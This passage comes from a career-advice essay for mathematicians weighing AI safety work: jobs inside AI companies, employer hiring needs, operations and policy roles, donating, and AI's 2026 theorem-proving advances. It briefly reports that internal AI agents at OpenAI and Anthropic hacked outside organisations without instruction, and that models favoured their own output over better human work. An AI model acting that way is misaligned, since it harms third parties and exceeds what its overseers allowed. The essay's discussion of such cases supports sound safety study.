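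The author's complaint doesn't apply to Tsimerman, who wrote about extinction a year before joining OpenAI. The author knew of no other academic mathematician who wrote publicly about the subject. For people like Tsimerman, who take the risk seriously and want to work on safety, the harder question is whether an AI company is a good place to do it.

### Safety work inside AI companies

The best argument for working inside an AI company is the access it gives researchers. BetaKit reports that in the weeks before Tsimerman's announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents they were using internally had hacked outside organisations without being explicitly told to. To find out why, a researcher needs the model, details of how it was trained and a record of what it did, but outsiders can study only what the company shows them.

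Access matters much less for theory. Someone who works on Levine's coin problem needs a whiteboard and perhaps a laptop, and Arditi and colleagues did their refusal experiment on models that anyone could download. Tsimerman's interests fall in between. A proof about how groups of agents behave doesn't require a secret model, but the mathematician has to know enough about real agents to choose sensible assumptions. Regular conversations with a company's engineers might provide that knowledge, and MAISI hopes to arrange them without making its visitors employees.

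Supporters also say that some safety work can only be done inside an AI company, because only the company can change how it trains and releases its models. Outsiders may invent a better safety test, but someone inside has to run it before launch and insist that colleagues take a bad result seriously. Such jobs matter more if, as Christiano worries, people will lose control of AI by applying good methods badly.

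Influence over the company's larger decisions is harder to get. Leike led an OpenAI safety team with Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders. In 2024 Leike resigned and accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give the team 20 per cent of its computing power, according to Fortune (2024). If the head of a team couldn't get the company to keep a promise like that, a new researcher is unlikely to get it to delay a product. Leike's resignation may itself have been a form of influence, since it told the public something that only an insider could know. But under OpenAI's exit terms, departing staff would lose shares they had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public.

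People who can easily find other work can speak more freely. A Fields medallist can resign, find another post within days and expect newspapers to print the reasons, while a junior researcher may have most of their savings in the company's shares and a visa that depends on the job. Staff can also speak out together, as they did in the employees' letter about pausing AI. This is safer for each of them, but a letter doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

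The main argument against joining an AI company's safety staff is that they help the company move faster. An engineer who makes a model give fewer harmful answers without making it worse at coding has also made a better product, which the company may be able to release sooner. A common reply is that someone else would take the job anyway. But a substitute who would do all the same harm would presumably do all the same good, so it would make no difference who took the job. The reply works only if the applicant differs from the substitute in some useful way, such as being more likely to report a dangerous result that a manager would prefer to ignore.

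Another objection is that well-known researchers lend OpenAI their credibility. The company can mention its Fields medallist when it assures a legislator that it takes safety seriously, and younger mathematicians may follow him there with less thought. Fame can also draw attention to the danger. Gowers used to worry more about climate change and had avoided thinking hard about extinction from AI, partly for fear of the moral responsibilities that might follow. An invitation from Tsimerman to join MAISI's panel prompted Gowers to study the subject and then write about it for other newcomers. But MAISI is an independent institute, so the invitation isn't evidence that Tsimerman needed to join OpenAI to have this effect.

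Some people who lose faith in one company start another. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. A commenter on *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a forum discussion of the news, asked whether this was becoming a disturbing pattern, in which an engineer leaves to found a safer company, commercial pressure takes over, and the race has one more competitor. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, made a less risky choice and launched a non-profit institute in January 2026. The institute campaigns for outside experts to audit the leading companies and is developing standards for such audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Knowing how a company works from the inside helps with that work, and the institute doesn't build AI that could add to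 the race.

On balance, the case for joining an AI company is strongest for an experienced experimenter whose project requires models that outsiders can't study. It is weaker for a theorist, who can do much of the same work elsewhere, and for a junior researcher who mainly hopes to change the company's strategy. It is weakest for someone whose job would be to make models more capable and who hopes to be a good influence on colleagues through informal conversation.

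### Questions to ask about a post

A candidate should first ask what they would be allowed to publish and who decides. When a company keeps a safety method to itself, rivals can't use it and outsiders can't check it. But even the least careful developers can use a cheaper way to train models once it is published. The best policy is therefore to share most safety results and hold back those that would mainly make AI more capable. One good sign is that the team has published something that embarrassed its employer. Independent institutes need a policy too. MAISI plans to publish quickly through lecture notes and blogs, without always waiting for peer review. This will help safety researchers but leaves less time to notice a result's dangerous uses.

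It also helps to find out who uses the team's results. A safety test probably won't prevent much harm if its results go only to the people who write the launch announcement. The candidate can ask when one of the team's results last delayed a release or changed how the company trained a model. A manager may have to leave out confidential details, but should be able to describe an example.

A candidate can judge what the work would speed up by asking whether colleagues who are trying to make models more capable would want the result. If they would, the candidate can then estimate how soon someone else would find it. Bringing a training method forward by a week does little harm, but two years may do a lot. The answer can change as the work improves. Wu and colleagues' method doesn't yet beat ordinary training, but if a later version did so on large networks, they would have to reconsider what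 to publish.

The candidate should decide beforehand what they would do if the company moved them to a different project. Companies reorganise often, and a researcher who joined to study deception may find a year later that their team is improving a product. Refusing is easier if they have already listed the projects they wouldn't accept and shown the list to a friend outside the company. They should also check the contract for terms about shares and about criticising the company, and save enough to live on for several months. Someone who can't afford to lose the job should assume that they will accept whatever project comes next, and judge the job on that basis.

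## Roles that need little mathematics, and what employers say they lack

Much of the work in AI safety requires no more mathematics than budgeting, and employers have said for several years that some of it is harder to staff than research. People who do badly on tests of technical ability, or who never wanted to take them, often conclude that employers want them. Many then search for months without finding a job, mainly because employers mostly lack experienced people who already understand the field, and few newcomers qualify.

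### What employers have reported

In early 2024, when yams and colleagues interviewed 31 people about the field's needs, most employers wanted iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda. Organisations with fewer than ten staff had little use for amplifiers, who manage projects and colleagues, because money was short and the founders could manage so small a team. They began to need amplifiers at around 20 staff. Few employers wanted more connectors, since a small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's ideas. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. yams and colleagues merged the anonymous answers into a consensus, so readers can't tell how many employers held each view.

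By late 2025 the main complaint among the 23 people MATS interviewed was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse, which limits how many juniors a team can take on, however much money it has. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they most trust recommendations from people they know who have worked with the candidate. They still preferred iterators, though most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. Governance employers lacked people who had worked in government, and many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how policy gets made. MATS did fewer interviews about governance, so this finding is less certain.

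In August 2025 a young applicant who had spent six months unsuccessfully applying for fellowships argued that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. The applicant's main evidence was a survey in which 25 leaders gave high marks to leadership, policy expertise and media experience. Moss and Sleegers (2025) report the full results in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. On a scale from 1 to 7, leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 and philosophical training 3.0, and technical skills generally scored lower than management. But the leaders were rating how valuable each skill would be to effective altruism as a whole, and they thought that only about 27 per cent of the movement's resources should go to AI. The organisers had also chosen many of them for their role in decisions about branding and funding, which may have raised the score for media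 skills.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) has better evidence about AI safety, because all 38 respondents ran organisations that try to make advanced AI go well. They had trouble finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who know about AI, and good chiefs of staff, who take over part of a leader's work. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many respondents named each group.

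The strongest claim about generalists came in April 2026 from Kairos, which trains people for the field, and a partner. After talking to about 30 senior people in six months, their staff reported that an advert for a researcher often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. An advert for a non-research post, they said, may attract hundreds of applications, but often only zero to five come from people with the necessary commitment, competence and knowledge of AI safety. They didn't name the employers. They were also describing only posts that require more knowledge of AI safety than a short course provides, so the figures don't apply to most accounting posts.

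The same people expected research fellowships to train seven or eight times as many people in 2026 as all other fellowships combined. Part of that gap arises because they counted several programmes for people who study policy as research. They estimated that employers hire only five to ten generalists a year from the programmes that train people to build up the field.

Several of these organisations run programmes for the people they say are scarce. Kairos was launching a residency for generalists at the time and has since raised $50 million for its programmes. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to change careers. MATS mainly trains junior researchers, so its report that senior supervisors are harder to find points to a limit on its own work. This doesn't make the reports wrong, since anyone who notices a shortage may reasonably start a programme to fix it, but they are less independent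 than they look. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which lists research managers, executives, founders and communicators, largely reports the views of Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that much of the published work on the subject comes from a few people.

Job adverts provide a useful check, because employers write them to fill posts. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) counted the skills that 80,000 Hours had attached to adverts on its job board over three years. The table shows the share of adverts with each skill, and an advert could have several.

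| Skill | All adverts | AI companies | Leadership posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Security | 19% | 49% | 6% |

Research was still the most common skill overall, but among the 349 leadership posts, 52 per cent called for management and only 9 per cent for research. 80,000 Hours recorded only the most important skills for each post, so someone who directs a research organisation may still need to understand its research. Many senior posts also never appear on a job board. The count measures what employers look for, which may differ from what they fail to find, because an advert that attracts a good candidate within a week counts as much as one that stays open for a year.

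There is fairly good evidence that employers lack experienced people who know the field, both in research and outside it. There is much less evidence that managers are scarcer than senior researchers, and hardly any that employers lack beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small count of adverts at eight AI safety organisations in 2026, found that 46 per cent of posts had a senior title and only 6 per cent were clearly open to people early in their careers.

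### Hundreds of applicants for an empty post

In 2026, two people who were trying to move into AI safety investigated why so many others were finding it hard. They approached about 20 organisations and based their first article on seven interviews and a written reply. For a second article, they interviewed seven employers and recruiters and 18 experienced people who were changing career. Most of the career changers had come forward because of the first article, which described the obstacles, so frustrated people were probably over-represented.

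One employer said that a single post running special projects had attracted 670 applications. Another regularly saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet posts in the field stayed unfilled for months.

Someone who has spent 15 years managing people in another industry has usually had little time for AI safety, so few applicants have experience in both. Suppose an employer needs someone who has managed people for years and knows AI safety well, and one in ten of its 670 applicants meets each requirement. If the two were unrelated, about seven applicants would meet both. If only one in 50 of the experienced managers knows the field, the employer can expect one or two suitable people, who may take another job first.

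The same people also apply for many posts. If 200 job-seekers, ten of them suitable, all apply for the same 20 posts, every employer can choose among ten good candidates, but ten posts will stay empty. An employer can therefore truthfully report plenty of good applicants even though the field has too few.

Employers may also overlook suitable people. One interviewee said that a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each CV, while an estimate published elsewhere is about five minutes per candidate, so reviewing 670 applications would take between six and 56 hours. Many applicants now use AI to tailor their CVs to the advert, and one recruiter had spoken to people who couldn't discuss the experience listed on theirs. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Employers who can't trust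 applications rely more on recommendations from people they know, which makes it even harder for outsiders to get hired.

Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, which can be reasonable. If a bad hire does twice as much harm as a good hire does good, the employer should make an offer only when the chance of success is above two in three. But caution can also make hiring slow. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

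Talk of a shortage can mislead applicants. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a freelance web designer's six-month attempt to enter the field. Marais redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations without pay, took a course, went to conferences and subscribed to every newsletter. Advisers said that the field needed such skills, but by June Marais had only some promising leads and no paid contract. One reader commented that if demand were so high, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and that people should say the field lacks "highly skilled generalists".

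Ben West, who was trying to hire such people, replied that this is hard to put in an advert. The word "senior" discourages talented young people, and "highly skilled" mostly tests an applicant's self-confidence. Asking trusted acquaintances for names avoids both problems, but West pointed out that it also excludes everyone outside that circle.

### Which roles suit whom

80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* is by someone who had assumed the field needed only technical talent and money, and went to graduate school for medieval history instead. It advises readers to ask what others come to them for help with and what most people seem oddly bad at. The answers can suggest quite different jobs.

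Operations jobs divide mainly into those that need professional expertise, which people in the field call "hard ops", and those that need judgement about AI safety, which they call "soft ops". Hard ops includes finance, payroll and legal compliance, and employers can usually hire for these from any industry. Soft ops includes recruiting researchers and running a fellowship, where the manager has to decide, for example, whether to give the last five places to theorists or to people who test models.

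How broad an operations job is also depends on the employer. A large organisation can give someone a narrow job in human resources, while the only operations person in a team of six may have to choose the office, plan the budget and decide which donors to approach. An accountant who wants to keep doing accounting is therefore better off looking at larger organisations first. People from other fields do get hired. According to the panel announcement *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, Joping Chai worked in consulting, online retail and Singapore's civil service before becoming people and operations manager at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems.

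Soft ops includes several jobs that are easy to confuse. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes programme managers as people who propose an event or fellowship, decide how to measure its success and run it. One expert found good programme managers much harder to hire than researchers because fewer people want the job. Recruiters have to know many people in the field and notice when an impressive candidate would not suit the organisation. They can also refer runners-up to other employers. A chief of staff may answer a chief executive's messages, lead a hiring round or draft public statements, and has to learn how that executive thinks. The job suits someone who enjoys making another person more effective and doesn't mind if they get the credit.

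Experienced managers are in the strongest position. Kidd thinks that someone who has managed and expanded a team of 30 or more could make a big difference at a leading AI safety organisation, even with little direct experience of AI. One non-profit plans to grow from about 40 to 80 staff within a year, and few researchers have overseen growth like that. The most senior people doing this work are chief operating officers, who set up the rules for hiring, pay and supervision and usually delegate the payroll.

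Research managers help researchers set goals, keep projects on schedule and get unstuck. They need to know something about the research but don't have to be great researchers, and Kidd suggests that project managers and executive coaches could do the job well. Coaching experience can also come from other careers. In *15 unconventional ways I used my generalist background*, a former school principal describes giving the director of an AI safety organisation weekly advice on leadership.

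Policy work suits people who are patient with institutions and can get on with those who disagree with them. Employers value time in government, but the leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, and they counted legal work and contributions to public consultations. Location and citizenship can matter as much as talent. Most American policy jobs require long periods in Washington, European ones are often in Brussels, and some government posts are open only to citizens or to people with a security clearance.

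Mathematicians have good reason to consider policy work. Research and policy was the most common pair of skills in the adverts that Zurek counted, and someone who understands what a safety test can prove and can explain it in two pages has both. But employers don't always recognise experience from outside the field. Several people in AI safety told a public health specialist, who had worked for more than 20 years, mostly in government, that former officials were too rigid for the field. Yet people in the field also complain that too few of them have government experience, which suggests that some employers overlook people they say they need.

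Only 44 of the 3,654 adverts called for legal skills, and 27 of those also called for policy skills. Zurek concludes that the field probably doesn't need to attract more lawyers. That seems right for lawyers who want to draft contracts or employment policies. A lawyer who can tell whether a bill would force an AI company to accept an outside audit would do better to apply for policy posts, which are about 20 times as common as legal ones.

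Demand for communicators is harder to judge. Kidd says the field lacks them, and in Zurek's count 21 per cent of adverts from non-profits asked for outreach skills, compared with 7 per cent overall. Yet one reader of Marais's account, who had worked in communications for more than 20 years, mostly on advanced technology, had heard from many people that communicators were needed but found no sign of this when looking for work. Employers may want communicators who already know the subject well, or they may want the work done but have no budget for it. A person can test the demand by making something, such as a short video that explains one risk to people who never read about AI, and offering it to an organisation that might use it.

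Security is the best choice for many technical people who don't enjoy research. The AI companies asked for it in almost half of their adverts, and few programmes in the field teach it. Someone who already protects a bank's computers has most of the skills needed to protect a trained model from theft, though security work requires much more programming than the other roles described here. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that AI systems' growing skill at hacking may change what employers need.

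Grantmaking lies between research and management. 80,000 Hours says people often become grantmakers after years of work in the area they will fund. However, some grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, joined soon after university, and one of them says that even junior staff can help shape its technical strategy. Critics have asked whether people with so little experience of advocacy should decide which advocates get money. A grantmaker answered that advocates rarely learn which of their actions worked, so their experience teaches them less than one might expect. That may be true of a campaign's effects, but someone who has run a campaign should still be better at judging whether a budget is realistic.

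Candidates for all these jobs have to show that they can do the work. Many advisers tell them to write in public, but West shares Marais's doubts about this and would rather they "clearly demonstrate success in the thing" they want to do, which usually isn't writing. An event organiser, for example, could run a workshop for 30 people and publish its costs and the participants' comments. The residency that Kairos and its partner launched gives people with little experience a place to do such work. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes its first group, whose projects included a shared directory of talent and workshops for professionals who want to enter the field. But the residency lasts three months in Berkeley, which is difficult for anyone with a mortgage or young children.

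### Weeks or months

People in the field disagree about how long an experienced outsider needs to learn enough about AI safety to be useful. Several people in the 2026 interviews said a few weeks. One described a senior professional who arrived with no experience of AI safety, learned enough in weeks to handle relations with outside institutions, and made the organisation much more effective. Someone who did similar work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects thought a good programme manager could get to know any new field in two or three weeks.

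One of the people behind the April analysis replied that it can take months and often doesn't happen. Newcomers to AI safety tend to start with mistaken ideas about its priorities, and a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week. Another participant, who had run a small AI safety group, suspected that people who say it takes weeks have low standards.

They are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. A newcomer can learn the main arguments and the names of the major organisations in a few weeks. For roles outside technical research, 80,000 Hours' respondents thought a fellowship or a short course from the training organisation BlueDot could be enough for someone talented or with one to three years of relevant experience. Judgement takes longer to develop. For example, a new programme manager with two attractive workshop proposals may not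 see that one would mostly draw people who want to build more capable AI.

Employers also want commitment, which has little to do with knowledge. They worry that someone who doesn't care about the risk will leave for a better salary, or will choose projects that look good but achieve nothing. The interviewers suspected that some employers mistake ignorance of the field's vocabulary for a lack of commitment, which would mean they turn away people who could have learned the vocabulary in a week.

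Hiring an outsider can be the better choice even if they need months to learn the field. Suppose a manager with ten years' experience takes six months to learn it and then stays for another two and a half years. The employer loses at most a sixth of the manager's time, whereas an insider would need years to gain the same management experience. An employer who leaves the post empty for eight months while looking for someone with both management experience and knowledge of the field loses more time than the training would have taken.

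This reasoning fails if the newcomer makes serious mistakes while learning, or needs a lot of help from senior colleagues, who are already too busy. Many organisations have responded by promoting junior staff who know the field. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. That may be sensible when hiring a chief of staff, but it is riskier when hiring someone who has to double the size of an organisation, since a mistake in hiring or pay can take years to fix.

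Nobody has measured how quickly outsiders learn, though an employer could do it cheaply. It could give the same ten workshop proposals to recruits from outside the field who have finished their first month and to colleagues with years in AI safety, and ask each person which to fund. A senior person could then compare the decisions without knowing who made them. Short contracts would also provide evidence. One of Marais's readers suggested that organisations hire outsiders for limited tasks, such as writing a communications plan or simplifying a recruitment process, so that both sides can see whether the person fits.

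### Researchers as managers

The applicant who complained in 2025 that too many researchers were being trained also described two imaginary candidates for a senior job managing people. The first wanted to be a researcher, went through MATS, worked in AI safety and eventually became a research manager. The second always wanted to manage, took a business degree at a competitive school and rose through a technology company before discovering AI safety in mid-career. The applicant thought that even if the second candidate had started a local AI safety group, many employers would still see the first as more committed, merely because MATS is a normal step in a researcher's career.

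A hiring manager replied that the first candidate would be the better choice, but that this had little to do with commitment. The manager had employed several people who looked less committed than either candidate. Researchers can learn to be adequate managers, the manager said, having trained some, but a manager without a technical background can't learn enough to make good decisions about which research to prioritise. Technology companies seem to agree, since the people who manage their engineers often have technical degrees. The applicant acknowledged having changed their mind.

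A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed with the hiring manager. The mathematician argued that an employer can teach leadership by gradually giving people more responsibility and feedback, but that many adults find mathematics distressing and no employer can send them away to study it for five years. The mathematician had once taught technical skills to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, and all of them dropped out. One class is weak evidence, but the result would probably not surprise most people who have taught mathematics to reluctant adults.

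The opposing argument is that choosing managers by their research ability wastes talent. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a fellowship that takes the 50 best researchers. If research ability is unrelated to management ability, those 50 will include only about five of the 100 best potential managers. The fellowship will reject the other 95, and some of them will conclude that the field has no use for them. More than five could get in if the same intelligence and diligence help with both research and management. The number could also be lower, since several employers told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. Those employers were looking for candidates who worked well with others and had some familiarity with AI safety.

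Making researchers into managers also takes them away from research. A senior researcher who spends half the week on budgets has less time to supervise juniors, and supervision was employers' greatest shortage in late 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that when an organisation can't find a leader, a researcher may take over out of duty. The post then looks filled, so outsiders don't see how hard it was to fill.

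Which candidate is better depends on the decisions the job involves. Someone who chooses between two interpretability projects has to understand both, and the hiring manager is right that few people without technical training will learn to do that. A chief operating officer mostly makes decisions about people and money and can ask a researcher about technical questions, so the experienced manager seems clearly better for that job. Research managers fall in between. They need only a modest knowledge of the research if they just keep projects moving, but much more if they also decide which projects continue.

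A mathematician who likes managing people is in an unusually good position, even if their own research is ordinary, because they can already follow technical arguments and can still learn to manage. Many never consider management because they have spent their lives among people who respect mathematical research more.

### Staying in one's field, or giving money

*Unsolicited career advice* argues that good candidates will almost always fill the non-technical posts at well-known organisations in effective altruism, so one more applicant adds little. It advises graduates to acquire technical skills or to work elsewhere, either to gain experience or to stay. This contradicts the April analysis, which describes posts with no suitable applicants, but the two probably describe different jobs. Many capable graduates apply for a junior post at a famous organisation, while a post that requires experience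 of running a large team may get no suitable applicants.

For a recent graduate who wants to go into operations or management, a demanding job outside AI safety is therefore often the best start. A growing company gives a young manager more people to manage, and more experienced managers to learn from, than most AI safety organisations can. The main risk is that powerful AI arrives before the experience pays off, so it makes sense to read about AI safety and meet people in the field while doing that job.

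Others should stay because they already have influence where they are. A civil servant who may soon be responsible for AI procurement could achieve less by leaving to write reports about it. Staying is also sensible for people who can't afford a long search. Of the 18 career changers in the second set of interviews, seven had reached a point where they felt unable to continue. Anyone who does search should decide beforehand how many months and how much money to spend, and avoid unpaid work that won't give them a detailed reference or something to show an employer.

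People can also give money, and the survey by Moss and Sleegers allows a rough comparison with taking a job. They asked leaders how much money would make up for hiring their second choice, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty. The averages were as follows.

| Post | Second choice instead of first | Nobody instead of first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | $88,737 | $272,222 |
| Senior | $455,278 | $1,450,000 |

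Suppose an employer's first choice for a junior post could instead stay in a well-paid job and give the employer $30,000 a year. Three years of donations would make up for the loss if the employer has a good second choice, and nine years if it would otherwise hire nobody. For a senior post, the figures are about 15 and 48 years. People who could get only a junior post, and whose closest competitor is almost as good, should therefore think seriously about donating, while experienced managers should usually take the job.

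These averages are very uncertain. The leaders' answers differed by a factor of 100 or more, and a few large answers raised the averages, so donations would catch up sooner for a typical employer. Some leaders found the questions hard to understand, and most of them worked on building effective altruism, not on AI safety.

The value of a donation also depends on what other donors do. Some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on making AI go well in the coming years, and an organisation that has money but can't find a director gains little from another $30,000. But Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, and it doesn't fund some whole groups of projects. Its staff say they lack the time to look into everything promising. A donor who personally knows a good small project may be able to fund it when no large funder would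 have.

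## How long mathematical skill will stay scarce

Career advice usually assumes that a skill someone learns now will still be useful in ten years. For mathematics, that became much less certain in 2026, when AI began to prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. A student's mathematical skill may lose much of its value during a four-year doctorate. But AI is much better at some research tasks than at others.

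### What AI proved in 2026

In February, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research whose solutions they hadn't yet published. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) reports that two commercially available systems did badly on them, but a Google DeepMind system solved six within about a week. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra with an equation short enough for a tweet, according to *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026).

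The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Problems. One asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), OpenAI solved it in September by running about ten thousand AI agents for 88 hours. On 6 October the company released hundreds of results at once. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts the number at 706, while *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts.

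The most famous of the seven was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. According to the hypothesis, all these zeros lie on a certain line, except for some that mathematicians understand well. Mathematicians had long known that the other zeros are less than 1/2 away from the line. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of OpenAI's October results showed the distance is at most 3/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved that the distance is zero.

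The proof is more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. According to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge has since admitted that the code is full of junk, though it passes the check.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. In August, Howlett (2026) reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had only made progress on a related question. Williams writes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help. A panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*,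 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s when asked in July, and later in about 2035.

### How mathematicians responded

Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Twenty-five Fields medallists then argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that solving problems is only a means to understanding. A famous problem used to be valuable because solving it required new ideas, which mathematicians then simplified for years until students could learn them. AI companies treat these problems as benchmarks and often announce a solution before anyone has identified what is new in it.

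De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight, so AI has not proved the Riemann hypothesis at all. This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof", since the computer check establishes that the hypothesis is true. Experts can also follow at least some AI proofs. They have worked through the October result on the zeta function, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Gamburd worries more about future proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime. AI companies train models on whether their proofs pass a proof checker, which doesn't require that a person be able to read them.

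An unreadable proof may be worth more in AI safety than in pure mathematics. Nearly all mathematicians already believe the Riemann hypothesis, so learning that it is true would tell them little. Someone who runs a program that controls an AI agent's access to the internet may have no idea whether the agent can get around it, so a bare yes or no would be very useful. If the program will change later, though, they need to understand the proof well enough to know which changes would make it fail.

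Others have written about what mathematicians should do now. Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, wrote in March that AI would soon prove theorems better than people and that mathematicians should take charge of the tools. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want universities to hire on the strength of talks, discussions and oral examinations, and to rely less on papers. AI safety employers have the same reason to do so, since a theorem on a CV now shows less about what the applicant understands.

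### Four tasks within research

AI is strongest at proving a claim that someone has already stated precisely. A proof checker can check a model's proofs without a human judge, so a company can train the model on millions of attempts. Etingof and Gerovitch caution that successes alone don't show how many attempts failed or how much computing and human guidance each one took. Even so, it is now unwise for any mathematician to plan a career on being able to prove things that AI can't. For anyone who hopes to enter AI safety by solving one of the open problems in Levine's collection, a good first step is to give the problem to a model.

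Running experiments is harder to automate completely. Staff at some leading AI companies told MATS in late 2025 that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents began to write whole features. Senior engineers gained much more from these tools than juniors because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years, between late 2027 and late 2030. MATS has not checked how well the predictions in its previous report held up, so these dates are only a rough guide.

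Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole, and that humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it.

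AI could write most of the code and still speed up research only a little, because coding is one part of the work. Suppose that coding takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 4 per cent of the original time and everything else still takes 60, for a total of 64 per cent. The project is about 1.6 times faster, or less if people need extra time to check the code. The 88 per cent is also hard to interpret, because a change counts as needing a human whether the person wrote one sentence of guidance or half of the code.

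A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or the two accounts may use different standards of importance. A company also has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in an interview. For someone choosing a career, both accounts suggest that experimenters still have work, but that the work is moving from writing code to directing and correcting it.

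People still seem clearly better than AI models at choosing which question to work on. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Epoch AI studies trends in AI, so models might do better or worse on safety research. But they would need the same abilities there, since a first attempt at a definition, for example, is rarely a good one.

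The Riemann proof is less clear evidence. In the account Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods from a much simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he describes one of its suggestions, which he thinks would astonish other mathematicians. So a human chose the direction, but AI contributed some of the ideas, and the line between the two tasks isn't sharp.

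Mathematicians have proposed tests for the kind of creativity that AI has not clearly shown. Gowers observed in August that most of AI's successes were counterexamples, which it found through wide knowledge and by trying approaches that people would think unlikely to work. He wanted to see proofs whose methods are surprising at first but later seem natural. Peter Sarnak, a number theorist, suggested giving an AI no outside data or theory and asking it to settle a conjecture whose known proof required mathematicians to build new theories. Gamburd reports that Sarnak expects the AI to fail. Sarnak's test may be too strict for career purposes, because employers will use systems trained on the whole literature.

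There is least evidence about judging whether a result matters for safety. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that even when a proof is written in Lean, experts must check that the theorem is the one they wanted. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which fits into a few lines that thousands of mathematicians know. Suppose instead that a company announces a proof that its model refuses every request on a list of dangerous ones. If a programming error has left the list empty, the theorem is true and the checker accepts the proof, but the model may refuse nothing. Someone has to read the definitions to catch this, and then ask whether even the intended list covers what criminals would request.

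AI can help with this, and a model would probably notice an empty list. But Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a serious weakness in a judge. AI safety has a further problem of its own, because people who aren't sure they can trust a model can't settle the question by asking that model whether its safety proof is relevant. They may want human judges for some time after AI has become better at judging than humans.

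### Does mathematical training gain or lose value?

One view is that mathematical training is losing value because AI makes proofs easier to produce. Employers used to need a mathematician to find out whether a conjecture was true, and now an amateur using AI can sometimes do it. AI also raises the output of whoever would otherwise do the job, so the mathematician's advantage over that person, and thus their counterfactual impact, shrinks. This argument is strong for people whose main gift is solving problems that others have set, which is what mathematical contests measure.

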